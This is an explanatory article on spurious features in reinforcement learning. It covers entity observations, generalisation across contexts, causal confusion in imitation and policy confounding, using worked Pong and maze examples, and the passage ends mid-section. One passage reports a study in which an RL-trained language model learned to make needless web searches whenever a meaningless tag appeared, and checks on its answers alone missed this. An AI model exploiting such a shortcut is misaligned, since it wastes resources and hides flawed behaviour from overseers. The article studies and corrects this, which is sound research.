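# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning from entity observations, and invariant representations as a safeguard

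## What an agent observes, and what can change after training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward in an environment such as a game, a simulated road or a robot's workspace. In many applications, the agent receives a list of the things around it, such as players or vehicles, with their positions, speeds and types, rather than an image. The best action depends on some entries in that list. Other entries, called spurious features, are only correlated with the best action during training. An agent that relies on a spurious feature can score well in training and then fail when the environment behaves differently. One proposed safeguard is an invariant representation, which recodes the list so that a specified kind of change doesn't affect the agent's input, or so that the input keeps the same relation to reward or to the best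 action in every environment.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state s′. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as

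⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) the reward for that step. P contains the dynamics of the environment, meaning the rules by which its state changes, including how other things in it behave. The last symbol, γ, is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

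The agent acts through a policy, written π: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected return as large as possible, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

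An agent rarely has access to the whole state. Instead, it receives an observation, which an observation function O determines from the state. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so agents that play from the screen commonly take the last few frames together as input.

### Lists of entities, pixels and computed relations

An entity observation lists the objects or agents in a scene and gives attributes for each. In Pong, the early video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, it could look like this at one instant (the numbers are invented, and y is the height above the bottom of the screen):

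| Identity | Type | x | y | Velocity (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | paddle | 140 | 48 | (0, 2) |
| ball | ball | 96 | 62 | (3, −1) |
| opponent | paddle | 16 | 62 | (0, −1) |

The observation is raw if the policy receives all these numbers unchanged, with no relations computed from them. Existing software uses much the same format. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides versions of the Atari 2600 games that describe every object by its category, position, width, height and colour. The driving simulator highway-env produces one row per vehicle with its position and velocity along two axes, and the agent's own car is always in the first row (Farama Foundation, *Observations*).

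Some of the information in such a table is bookkeeping. Highway-env fixes the number of rows to keep the input size constant. When fewer vehicles are in sight, the software fills the spare rows with zeros, and an extra column called "presence" marks which rows are real. The user can also choose whether the rows are sorted or shuffled. In the documentation's sorted example, the rows are ordered by increasing distance from the agent's car, so a vehicle's row number gives some information about its distance, although the row number is not a property of the vehicle. The Atari lists can also include the score and the number of lives left, which are displays and play no part in the game itself. Delfosse and colleagues remark that agents should in principle be able to ignore these, but they supply a switch that removes them.

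Pixels are the usual alternative. In another example from the highway-env documentation, the observation is a stack of four greyscale images, each 128 by 64 pixels, or 32,768 numbers in total. None of these numbers is a position or a speed, so the network has to work out where the cars are before it can choose an action. The default list of five vehicles with five attributes each has only 25 numbers. A small set of object attributes can be enough for control. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents only the x and y of each moving object over the last two frames, and in eight Atari games these agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels. Some problems, such as controlling a power grid, have no sensible picture, according to Jankovics, Garcia Ortiz and Alonso (2022). *Efficient entity-based reinforcement learning*, their paper, adds that where a picture does exist, as with objects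 on a radar, it can lose small but important details.

A designer can also compute relations between entities before passing observations to the policy. Suppose a car 25 metres ahead in the next lane is driving at 15 metres per second. Instead of the car's position and speed, highway-env can report the time the agent would take to reach it if they were in the same lane. This is 5 seconds if the agent drives at 20 metres per second and 2.5 seconds at 25. At 15, the agent would never reach the car. Jankovics and colleagues used both relative and absolute observations under the name entity-based learning. In their own test world, they described each entity by its type, its distance from the agent and its angle. In Atari, they used its colour and absolute coordinates. The difference matters for generalisation because shifting the whole scene sideways changes the coordinates but not the distances.

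Whichever attributes are chosen, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of entities. Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, write the set of states as a product S₁ ⊗ S₂ ⊗ … ⊗ S_N, with one factor per entity. If each entity could be in ten conditions, three entities would allow a thousand states and six would allow a million. An agent encounters a small part of these in training and has to act sensibly in the rest.

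### Training on some environments, testing on others

Ordinary practice in reinforcement learning was for a long time to test an agent in the very environment that trained it. To ask about anything else one needs a family of environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define such a family as a contextual Markov decision process. A context c, which may be a single number, a list of parameters or the seed of a level generator, picks out one member of the family. It stays fixed during an episode, that is, one run from start to finish. Everything that may vary becomes a function of c:

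M(c) = ⟨S, A, P(s′ | s, a, c), R(s, a, c), ρ(s₀ | c), O(s, c), γ⟩

Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state s₀, and O is again the observation function. All members of the family share the same sets of states and actions. The contexts listed in *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) include gravity, the weight of a robot's payload and the placement of walls. Kirk and colleagues suggest that in medicine the context could be the patient, since patients respond differently to the same treatment.

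Zero-shot generalisation is performance in contexts that the agent has not trained on, without further training there. The experimenter trains one policy on a set of training contexts and measures its expected return on a set of test contexts. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a widely used collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels, the agent trains for up to 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. The difference between training return and test return is the generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues point out that the gap can mislead by itself, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in both sets of contexts and so has a gap of about zero. The gap should therefore be reported together with the test return.

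Whether the policy can see c also matters. Biedenkapp gives a minimal case with two contexts and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1, where the agent earns a reward only if its action differs from the context. If the contexts are equally likely, a policy that sees neither c nor any past reward can do no better than guess at random. In less extreme cases, a policy with memory may infer the context from what has happened so far in the episode, and the definition of zero-shot generalisation permits this.

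### Display, entities and dynamics

Several parts of the formula for M(c) can depend on c, and a change in each part poses a different problem.

A change of display alters only O. The state, rules and rewards stay the same, but the state looks different to the agent. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines visual generalisation as a policy keeping the same expected return when irrelevant visual aspects of the observation function change. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a set of altered Atari games, includes such a change of display for Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The altered version paints all the cars the same colour, such as black.

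Changing which entities are present alters ρ, the starting arrangement. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. *HackAtari* includes a version with the same route up but no monkeys or coconuts. In a list with a fixed number of rows, the missing entities would appear as rows of zeros.

A change of dynamics alters P. In another version of Freeway, every car drives at the same speed, so the cars travel in line. Their appearance and number stay the same.

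Delfosse and colleagues measured how these alterations affect agents that play from pixels. Agents trained on the original Freeway scored 31.4 on average in that game, 24.6 when all the cars had the same colour, and 20.4 when they all had the same speed. Agents trained on the altered games scored 32.7 and 29.1 respectively, so most of the loss came from changing the game after training, not from the altered games being harder. The Kangaroo result is much less clear. The score fell from 1,838 to 0 when the monkeys were removed, but agents trained without monkeys also scored 0, so the drop could reflect either a failure to transfer or a failure to learn that version at all.

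How we classify these changes depends partly on how we model the problem. An opponent is an entity, but its behavior is part of the dynamics if we model it as part of the environment rather than as a second learner. Rewards can also change, but that is a separate problem because the policy then usually needs some indication of the new goal.

A safeguard against one kind of change may not protect against another. In the driving example of Kirk and colleagues, weather and time of day affect the observation function, while the road surface affects the transitions, so learning to drive at dusk teaches a policy nothing about ice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that acted on lists of objects were insensitive to changes of colour, as expected, but scored much lower after most changes to gameplay.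 *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026), which separates the rules of an environment from its physical layout and location, tested another partial safeguard. Agents learned to predict the effects of their actions in one room. When the experimenters moved the room, predictions based on distances to obstacles held up far better than predictions based on global position. The experimenters kept the rules of movement and reward fixed throughout, so the result does not show whether using distances would help if those rules changed.

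Benchmark scores on unseen levels often measure only some kinds of generalisation. The levels of Procgen differ in colours, backgrounds and the placing of obstacles and enemies, but Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that they all share the same transition dynamics and rewards. Success on unseen Procgen levels is therefore no evidence that an agent can handle changed dynamics. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation and found that 42 varied the starting state and 29 the observation function, but only 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone. They attribute this largely to convenience, because redrawing or rearranging a simulated world is easier than building one whose physics has adjustable parameters.

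### The ball and the opponent

A stripped-down version of Pong is enough to show how a spurious feature works. A ball is going to arrive on the agent's side at height b, and the agent must choose the height of its paddle so as to meet it. On the other side is the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. Its height is

e = c·b

and the agent's observation contains both b and e. The number c is the context. In training c = 1, so the opponent is always exactly level with the ball, as in the table of the Pong scene above, where both have a height of 62. With c = 0.5 the opponent would rise only half as high as the ball, and with c = 0 it would stay at the bottom of the screen wherever the ball went. The agent's task does not depend on c: its paddle has to be at b in every one of these environments. A new value of c is purely a change of dynamics, since the same three entities are there and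 the observation reports them in the same format.

The example slightly simplifies a real game. According to Blüml and colleagues, the opponent in the Atari version of Pong moves down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above it. The paddle's height is therefore strongly correlated with the ball's, and agents trained on the game come to rely on the opponent's position. The real paddle needs time to catch up with the ball, so its height only approximates the ball's. The formula leaves out this lag, and with c = 1 the two heights are identical at every step.

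## Why training reward does not single out the relevant features

In the simplified Pong game, the opponent's height e equals the ball's height b throughout training. A policy can therefore place its paddle correctly by following either one and earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the ball. However, only following the ball's height still works when the opponent behaves differently.

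### What makes a correlation spurious

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) defines spurious correlation with a causal graph, a diagram that has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A correlation between two variables is spurious if it doesn't reflect an arrow between them. Often the two variables have a common cause. In Pong, the ball's height determines both the height of the opponent's paddle and the best position for the agent's paddle, so these two rise and fall together. But moving the opponent's paddle by hand wouldn't change the agent's best position.

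A missing arrow does not by itself make a correlation dangerous. Suppose the observation also gave the ball's height in a different unit. The agent has no need of this copy, but a policy that used it would work wherever the original works. The opponent's height is a risk because its relation to the ball can change. An exact definition therefore has to refer to a family of environments. Let u stand for the relevant features and v for some other part of the observation. Then v is a spurious feature if

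- v is correlated with the best action in training,
- v adds no information about the best action, in any environment of the family, once u is known, and
- the correlation between v and the best action is different in at least one environment of the family.

The copy in another unit meets the first two conditions but not the last. A column of random numbers is noise and fails the first condition. A policy that gives weight to it loses reward in training, so training discourages this, except when the numbers look useful by chance in a small sample. The opponent's type is irrelevant but harmless, because it is always "paddle" and a value that never changes can't mislead the policy. The ball's height is useful in every environment and fails the second condition, because the best action depends on it.

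A policy free of shortcuts ignores v. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write this as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

which means that the probability of each action stays the same when v changes and u does not. In their example, a robot picks up an object, u is the object's shape and pose, and v is a background texture that always accompanied the object in training. The Pong training data cannot reveal whether a policy satisfies the equation for heights that differ, because they contain no observation in which e changes while b stays fixed.

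### Many rules with the same reward

Let the policy put the paddle at height p = w₁b + w₂e, and let the reward be minus the squared distance between paddle and ball. Since e = b in training, the paddle misses the ball by

p − b = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)b

This is zero for every ball whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the perfect rules form a line. The line includes the rule that uses only the ball, (1, 0), and the rule that uses only the opponent, (0, 1).

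Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. The slope of the squared error is 2(p − b)b with respect to w₁ and 2(p − b)e with respect to w₂. These slopes are equal in training, so both weights always change by the same amount. If both start at zero, b = 1 and the step size is 0.1, both weights are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 after the first three steps, and they approach 0.5. Any initial difference between the weights remains, so training that starts from (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2).

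If the opponent's height after training is e = c·b, with a new value of c, a rule with w₁ + w₂ = 1 misses the ball by w₂(1 − c)b. The table gives this distance for a ball at height 10.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Miss at c = 1 | Miss at c = 0.5 | Miss at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

With c = 0, the rule that gradient descent found starting from zero puts the paddle at 5 when the ball is at 10. More training games with c = 1 would not help, because each one imposes the same condition on the sum of the weights. A game with a different c would help, and a later section covers training on several environments.

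The real opponent lags slightly behind the ball, so let e differ from b by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², independent of b. The expected squared error is then (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² times the mean of b², plus w₂²σ². Now (1, 0) is the only rule with zero error, but the error at (0.5, 0.5) is just σ²/4. If the lag is typically one unit, the paddle is typically off by half a unit. Pong gives reward only for points, and a paddle several units long still hits the ball when it is slightly off. So an agent that also watches the opponent may never lose a point in training because of it.

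Wrong weights also do no damage as long as the correlation lasts. *CIVIL* (2025) illustrates this with a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. It will perform just as well until someone moves the bowl, so a test in the training environment can't detect the problem.

### A fixed part and a part that differs by level

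Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general scheme for such cases. They write the observation in level θ of a game as

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the underlying state, f(s) is a part that follows the same formula in every level, g_θ(s) is a part whose formula differs by level, and h combines the two. In a platform game, f would supply the character, the monsters and the items, while g_θ would supply the background and textures. The rules of the game are the same in all levels. Observational overfitting is their name for an agent's reliance on properties of the observation that are irrelevant to those rules. In Pong, b is the fixed part and e = c·b is the part that varies. The variation there comes from the opponent's behaviour and not from the display, but the agent's input has the same structure.

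Song and colleagues analyse the scheme with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, the cost is quadratic in both, and the best action is a linear function of the state, a = Ls. The agent receives two lists of numbers, Us and Vs. The matrix U is the same in all levels, whereas each level has its own random V. Both matrices have orthonormal columns (UᵀU = I and VᵀV = I), so multiplying either list by the transpose of its matrix gives back the whole state. The policy is linear too:

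a = K₁Us + K₂Vs

With a single training level, choose any number α and set K₁ = αLUᵀ and K₂ = (1 − α)LVᵀ. The action becomes αLs + (1 − α)Ls = Ls, which is the best action in every state. There are thus infinitely many perfect policies, and α and 1 − α play the part of w₁ and w₂. In a new level with matrix V′, the same policy gives

a = αLs + (1 − α)LVᵀV′s

The product VᵀV′ averages to zero over random levels, so with α = 0.5 the agent applies about half the action it needs, plus a disturbance that depends on the level. Only α = 1 gives the right action on every level.

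Why doesn't gradient descent find α = 1? The one-step version of the problem shows this most clearly. The agent starts in a random state s, acts once, and pays half the squared length of s + a, so the best action is a = −s. Averaged over starting states, the cost is half the sum of the squared entries of

E = I + K₁U + K₂V

The gradient is EUᵀ for K₁ and EVᵀ for K₂, so both updates use the same matrix E and the same step size. If training starts at zero, the policy therefore always has the form K₁ = −DUᵀ and K₂ = −DVᵀ with one shared D. Then E = I − 2D, and the cost reaches zero at D = I/2, where the two parts of the observation contribute equally to the action, as in Pong. To reach the right policy, training would have to change K₁ by −Uᵀ/2 and K₂ by +Vᵀ/2. In the training level these changes alter the action by −s/2 and +s/2, which cancel, so the cost stays the same and the gradient in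 that direction is zero.

Random starting weights, which are normal for neural networks, make the problem worse. With n state variables and p level-specific inputs, each row of the policy has n + p weights, but one level constrains only n directions among them. Training leaves the starting weights unchanged in the other directions. Song and colleagues derive a formula for the expected cost on fresh levels. For n = 10, p = 1,000 and one training level, we calculate from it that a policy trained from zero has an expected cost of about 1.3, compared with 0 for the right policy and 5 for a policy that never acts. If the starting weights have variance 1, the expected cost is about 76, nearly all of it from the part of the starting weights that training did not change. Both trained policies have zero cost on the training level.

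In experiments on the full problem with many steps, the gap between training and test cost grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so four times as many inputs would about double the gap. The one-step formula shows no such growth. Song and colleagues suggest that the growth comes from the more complicated shape of the many-step cost.

They also found that the gap shrank when they replaced the single policy matrix with a product of several matrices, which is equivalent to adding linear layers to a network. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the extra layers don't let the policy represent any new rule. They only affect which of the many perfect rules gradient descent reaches. Widening the layers also helped. With non-linear networks on simulated control tasks, the benefit of extra size depended on the task and the type of network.

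Agents with the same training score can differ widely in how well they generalize. Song and colleagues trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Thirteen of the networks reached the same training score of 10.0, rounded to the nearest half point, but their scores on other levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so spurious features may not account for the whole drop. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) makes the similar, more general point that many policies may fit what the agent has observed, but few capture how the environment works.

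### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues first noticed the problem in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game where the character runs from left to right. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until it reached a reward of 5,000. Maps of which pixels most influenced its decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects. Because the game is deterministic, the timer is correlated with how far the character has come. The background moves backwards as the character moves forwards, so it is also correlated with progress.

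To test how much an agent could learn from the scoreboard alone, the experimenters removed everything else from the observation. The agent still reached a training reward of 5,000. It could not see the character, the ground or any enemy, so it must have learned to match its actions to the scoreboard readings.

They then did the opposite and covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. On 11 unseen levels, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a more elaborate one. These gains are modest, though they are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. Test reward stayed far below 5,000, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the test divides each level into several starting positions. Other spurious features, such as the clouds and textures, remained visible.

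The black rectangle worked because a person had recognised that the scoreboard was irrelevant. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of the same remedy, using CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, with spurious features added. A version of a standard learning algorithm built to ignore these features removed 99.8 to 100 per cent of the performance gap. Little of the problem remains once someone has listed the features to ignore, but reward in a single environment does not provide that list.

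### Causal confusion in imitation

Spurious features cause similar trouble when an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes both the road and the dashboard can predict braking well from the light, but when it drives the car, it brakes only if the light is already on. An identical network with the dashboard masked out has to use the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well. A cloned policy suffers from causal confusion, or causal misidentification, when it fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on the action's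 cause.

A typical symptom is that more information leads to worse behaviour. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the observation in two control problems and three Atari games, including Pong. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well. The comparison policy received random noise in place of the previous action in the control problems, and saw the original screen in the games. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. But when they had to act, the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse. Adding noise did not have this effect, which fits the distinction between noise and a spurious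 feature.

The strength of a correlation doesn't show which inputs are causes. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, a spurious input, carried 0.654. Someone who kept the two most informative inputs would therefore keep the previous action and discard a true cause.

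They also reproduce figures from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which only one of two networks received the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Researchers have described the same problem under other names. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the habit of repeating the previous action the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) adds the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also mentions another explanation, covariate shift, in which the policy's own mistakes lead it into situations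 that the expert never recorded. The two explanations are compatible, because a spurious feature does harm only when conditions shift, and a policy's own mistakes are one source of such a shift. But covariate shift alone doesn't explain why one extra input makes the policy worse when the recordings and the type of network stay the same. The problem remains open. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each known case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

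### Does trial and error remove the problem?

A cloned policy never tests its actions during training. A reinforcement learning agent usually does, which gives rise to an objection: trial and error should separate causes from mere correlations. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, make the case formally. Visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but avoiding the doctor makes nobody healthier. Mistakes of this kind arise when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Recordings of another driver may contain such a factor, for example if the driver reacted to the tail light of the car in front and the recording leaves it out. An agent that learns from its own actions has access to everything those actions were based on. The reward it observes after an action is then a fair estimate of what the action causes:

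P(r | s, a) = P(r | s, do(a))

where do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, whatever would normally have determined it.

De Haan and colleagues support the objection with an experiment on an imitation method that lets the learner act in the environment and compares its behaviour with the expert's. On a simulated hopping robot, the method's results with and without the previous action in the observation did not differ significantly, though it needed about 1,500 episodes of practice. The brake light example suggests why practice helps. The agent's own actions control the light, so the correlation breaks when the agent acts. If it brakes only when the light is on, it never begins to brake, so it crashes and loses reward.

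In Pong, the agent cannot identify the relevant features from the effects of its actions alone, because it controls the height of its own paddle but not the opponent's. When ball and opponent are both at 10, it can learn exactly what reward follows from moving to 10, to 5 or to any other height. These estimates are all correct causal effects in Schulte and Poupart's sense, but none of them covers a ball at 10 with an opponent at 0, where the rules that are perfect in training disagree. Schulte and Poupart's argument concerns the effects of actions and does not establish which inputs a policy will use to choose them.

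Even when an agent's actions could break a correlation, the agent has to try them. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that causal confusion also occurs in online reinforcement learning if the agent explores too little, and that mild changes to the environment can then cause catastrophic failure. This happens even to algorithms mathematically guaranteed to behave near-optimally after a limited number of mistakes, because the guarantee covers reward in the training environment, where a shortcut can be near-optimal. The proposed remedy is an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) explains that an agent's settled behaviour can even create new spurious correlations, a mechanism covered in the next section.

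*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) proves a related result for starting states not seen in training. It studies linear-quadratic problems in which infinitely many policies have the lowest possible training cost. If training never visits a direction of the state space, the learned policy applies no control in that direction. If the system's own dynamics move it through every direction, policy gradient picks a much better policy from this set. With 5 state variables and 20 steps per episode, the paper's bound puts the remaining error at about a tenth of that of a policy that ignores the unseen directions. The equal split in the one-step example therefore doesn't hold in general, because in longer problems the outcome also depends on the states the agent passes through. But this helps only if some of those states separate the relevant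 feature from the spurious one, and in Pong with c = 1 no state does.

An experiment with language models shows that an agent can learn a shortcut by trial and error when it can't separate the features. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and the model was rewarded only for a correct final answer. They put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. The model could choose its tools but not its questions, so in training it never saw the tag on a mathematics problem. When they then added the tag to school-level mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0 per cent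 with the tag, 84.4 without) because it could ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

Not every equally strong correlation had this effect. Putting tags that resembled computer code on the mathematics problems caused few needless uses of Python on factual questions. The model had improved a great deal at factual questions during training but hardly at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts form around tools the agent has learned to use well. The tag's meaning also mattered, as code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points. The algebra of a tie shows which rules fit the training data, but a network's earlier learning also affects which of them it adopts. Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every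 tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, which reduced searches on the tagged school problems to 0.2 per cent.

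## How an agent's own behaviour creates correlations

In the simplified Pong game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball whatever the agent does, so the correlation exists before training begins. An agent's own behaviour can also create a correlation between two things that the environment leaves independent. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

One example is an office robot that has learned two errands, fetching coffee and making copies. It can reach the coffee machine through a corridor or through the printer room. The corridor is shorter, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked one day, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee but comes back with a copy. It had learned to associate being in the printer room with an order for copies, a correlation that existed only because it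 always took the shorter route to the coffee machine.

Early in training, the agent acts almost at random and encounters many combinations of circumstances. It then repeats whatever earned the most reward, so a few trajectories (sequences of states and actions) come to dominate its training data. In these trajectories, one variable may be enough to predict another. The network can then stop using one of the two without losing reward, and further training on the same trajectories can erase what it had learned about the difference between them.

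### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal, and it must cross the maze to the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for reaching that goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only in the starting cell. It can remember past observations, so it has the information it needs to choose the correct goal.

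At first the agent has to remember the signal, because the agent's location doesn't indicate which goal is right. Later it settles on one path for each colour, along the top row after a green signal and along the bottom row after a purple one. From the second step onwards, its row reveals the signal. Other routes are equally short, but the agent can forget the signal only if its two paths don't overlap.

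The agent gains less from remembering the signal as it enters the wrong row less often. Suppose both signals are equally likely, and the agent enters the wrong row with probability δ and stays there until the end of the corridor. If it then chooses the goal by its row alone, it picks the wrong goal in a fraction δ of episodes and loses 2 points each time. The table ignores the small loss of reward from any extra steps.

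| Chance of entering the wrong row (δ) | Chance that an agent in the top row saw green | Average loss from forgetting the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

The experimenters trained agents in this maze with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm. They then tested the agents in a version with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes an agent slip between the top and bottom rows. An agent that saw green can now slip into the bottom row, and it has learned to go from there to the purple goal. Average return on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to their usual paths.

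The ice changes the dynamics, but its only purpose is to push the agent off its path. An agent in the original maze can also cross from one row to the other after seeing green. Suau and colleagues therefore call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning good performance on other trajectories through the same environment. A robot whose training environment had no wet floors faces a different problem when it first drives on one.

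To check that the agents ignored the signal, the experimenters gave the trained network the same history twice, changing only the signal's colour, and compared the action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the colour strongly affected these probabilities at the far end of the top row. By 100,000 steps this effect had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and then lost that ability through further training.

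### What a representation has to keep

Suau and colleagues use definitions from the theory of state abstraction to describe the loss. They treat a state s as a list of variables and a representation Φ as a function that keeps some of them. In the maze, the full list is the history of locations, actions and signals.

A representation is Markov if, for every state and every action,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

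P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

The variables kept by a Markov representation predict the reward and their own next values as well as the full list of variables does. The representation is minimal if this would no longer be true after removing any other variable.

The policy-specific versions relax the requirement. A representation is π-Markov if the equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. It is π-minimal if no further variable can be removed without breaking the equations on those states and actions. With π as the settled policy, the maze provides an example of each once the agent has left the starting cell.

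| Representation | Example in the maze | Where it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | first signal, location, latest signal reading | everywhere |
| Minimal | first signal, location | everywhere |
| π-minimal | location | on the two usual paths |

The first proposition compares the last two rows. For any policy and any minimal representation, some π-Markov representation uses only variables from the minimal one, and in some cases fewer of them. In an extreme case, the policy never leaves the starting cell. The agent then always sees the same state and receives the same reward, so the π-minimal representation contains no variables.

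The definition of policy confounding uses the do-operator again, this time on the representation instead of the action. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the prediction of the next state. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits. The right side covers every state with the same values of the kept variables, visited or not. For an agent at the green goal, the left side is +1, because the settled policy goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, since someone could place the agent there after a purple signal.

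Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov representation needs fewer variables than the minimal Markov representation, policy confounding is the reason. Without confounding, the smaller representation's predictions would also hold for unvisited states, so it would be Markov everywhere. That is impossible, because no Markov representation can have fewer variables than the minimal one.

In Pong, the policy may use the opponent's height, which it doesn't need. The agent in the maze does need its location, but it mistakenly uses location in place of the signal as well. A second proposition shows that policy confounding can also bring in useless variables, because a π-minimal representation may contain some that no minimal representation includes. For example, an agent that always follows the same route could use a clock to infer its location. The scoreboard in Sonic played a similar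 role.

### Why a compact representation can fail

In the maze, a network that ignores the signal has a more compact representation but a worse one, because the agent needs the signal on the ice. Location alone is enough for full reward in training, so a method that looks for the fewest variables consistent with the training data would discard the signal.

This can also happen without the agent forgetting the past. In Diversion, another small maze by Suau and colleagues, the agent observes its full position as eight binary numbers, with the first seven indicating the column and the last indicating the row. The best path stays in the top row, so once the agent has settled on it, the last number never changes and the agent can ignore it. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where the right action depends on that number. An agent could come to ignore an attribute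 in an entity list in the same way, if its habits kept that attribute constant.

The same concern applies to methods that group states by how similar they are under the current policy. Suau and colleagues argue that such a grouping may generalise poorly to other trajectories. A small representation is therefore not a safeguard by itself, because its reliability also depends on which states and actions the agent had experienced when it learned what to discard.

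### Keeping the experience broad

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from data collected by the current policy. In the same three mazes (the third is described below), Suau and colleagues compared it with DQN (deep Q-network), an off-policy algorithm that also learns from older data stored in a replay buffer. PPO's test return fell in each maze after the agent settled on a policy. DQN kept performing optimally in both the original and the altered mazes long after it had found the best policy.

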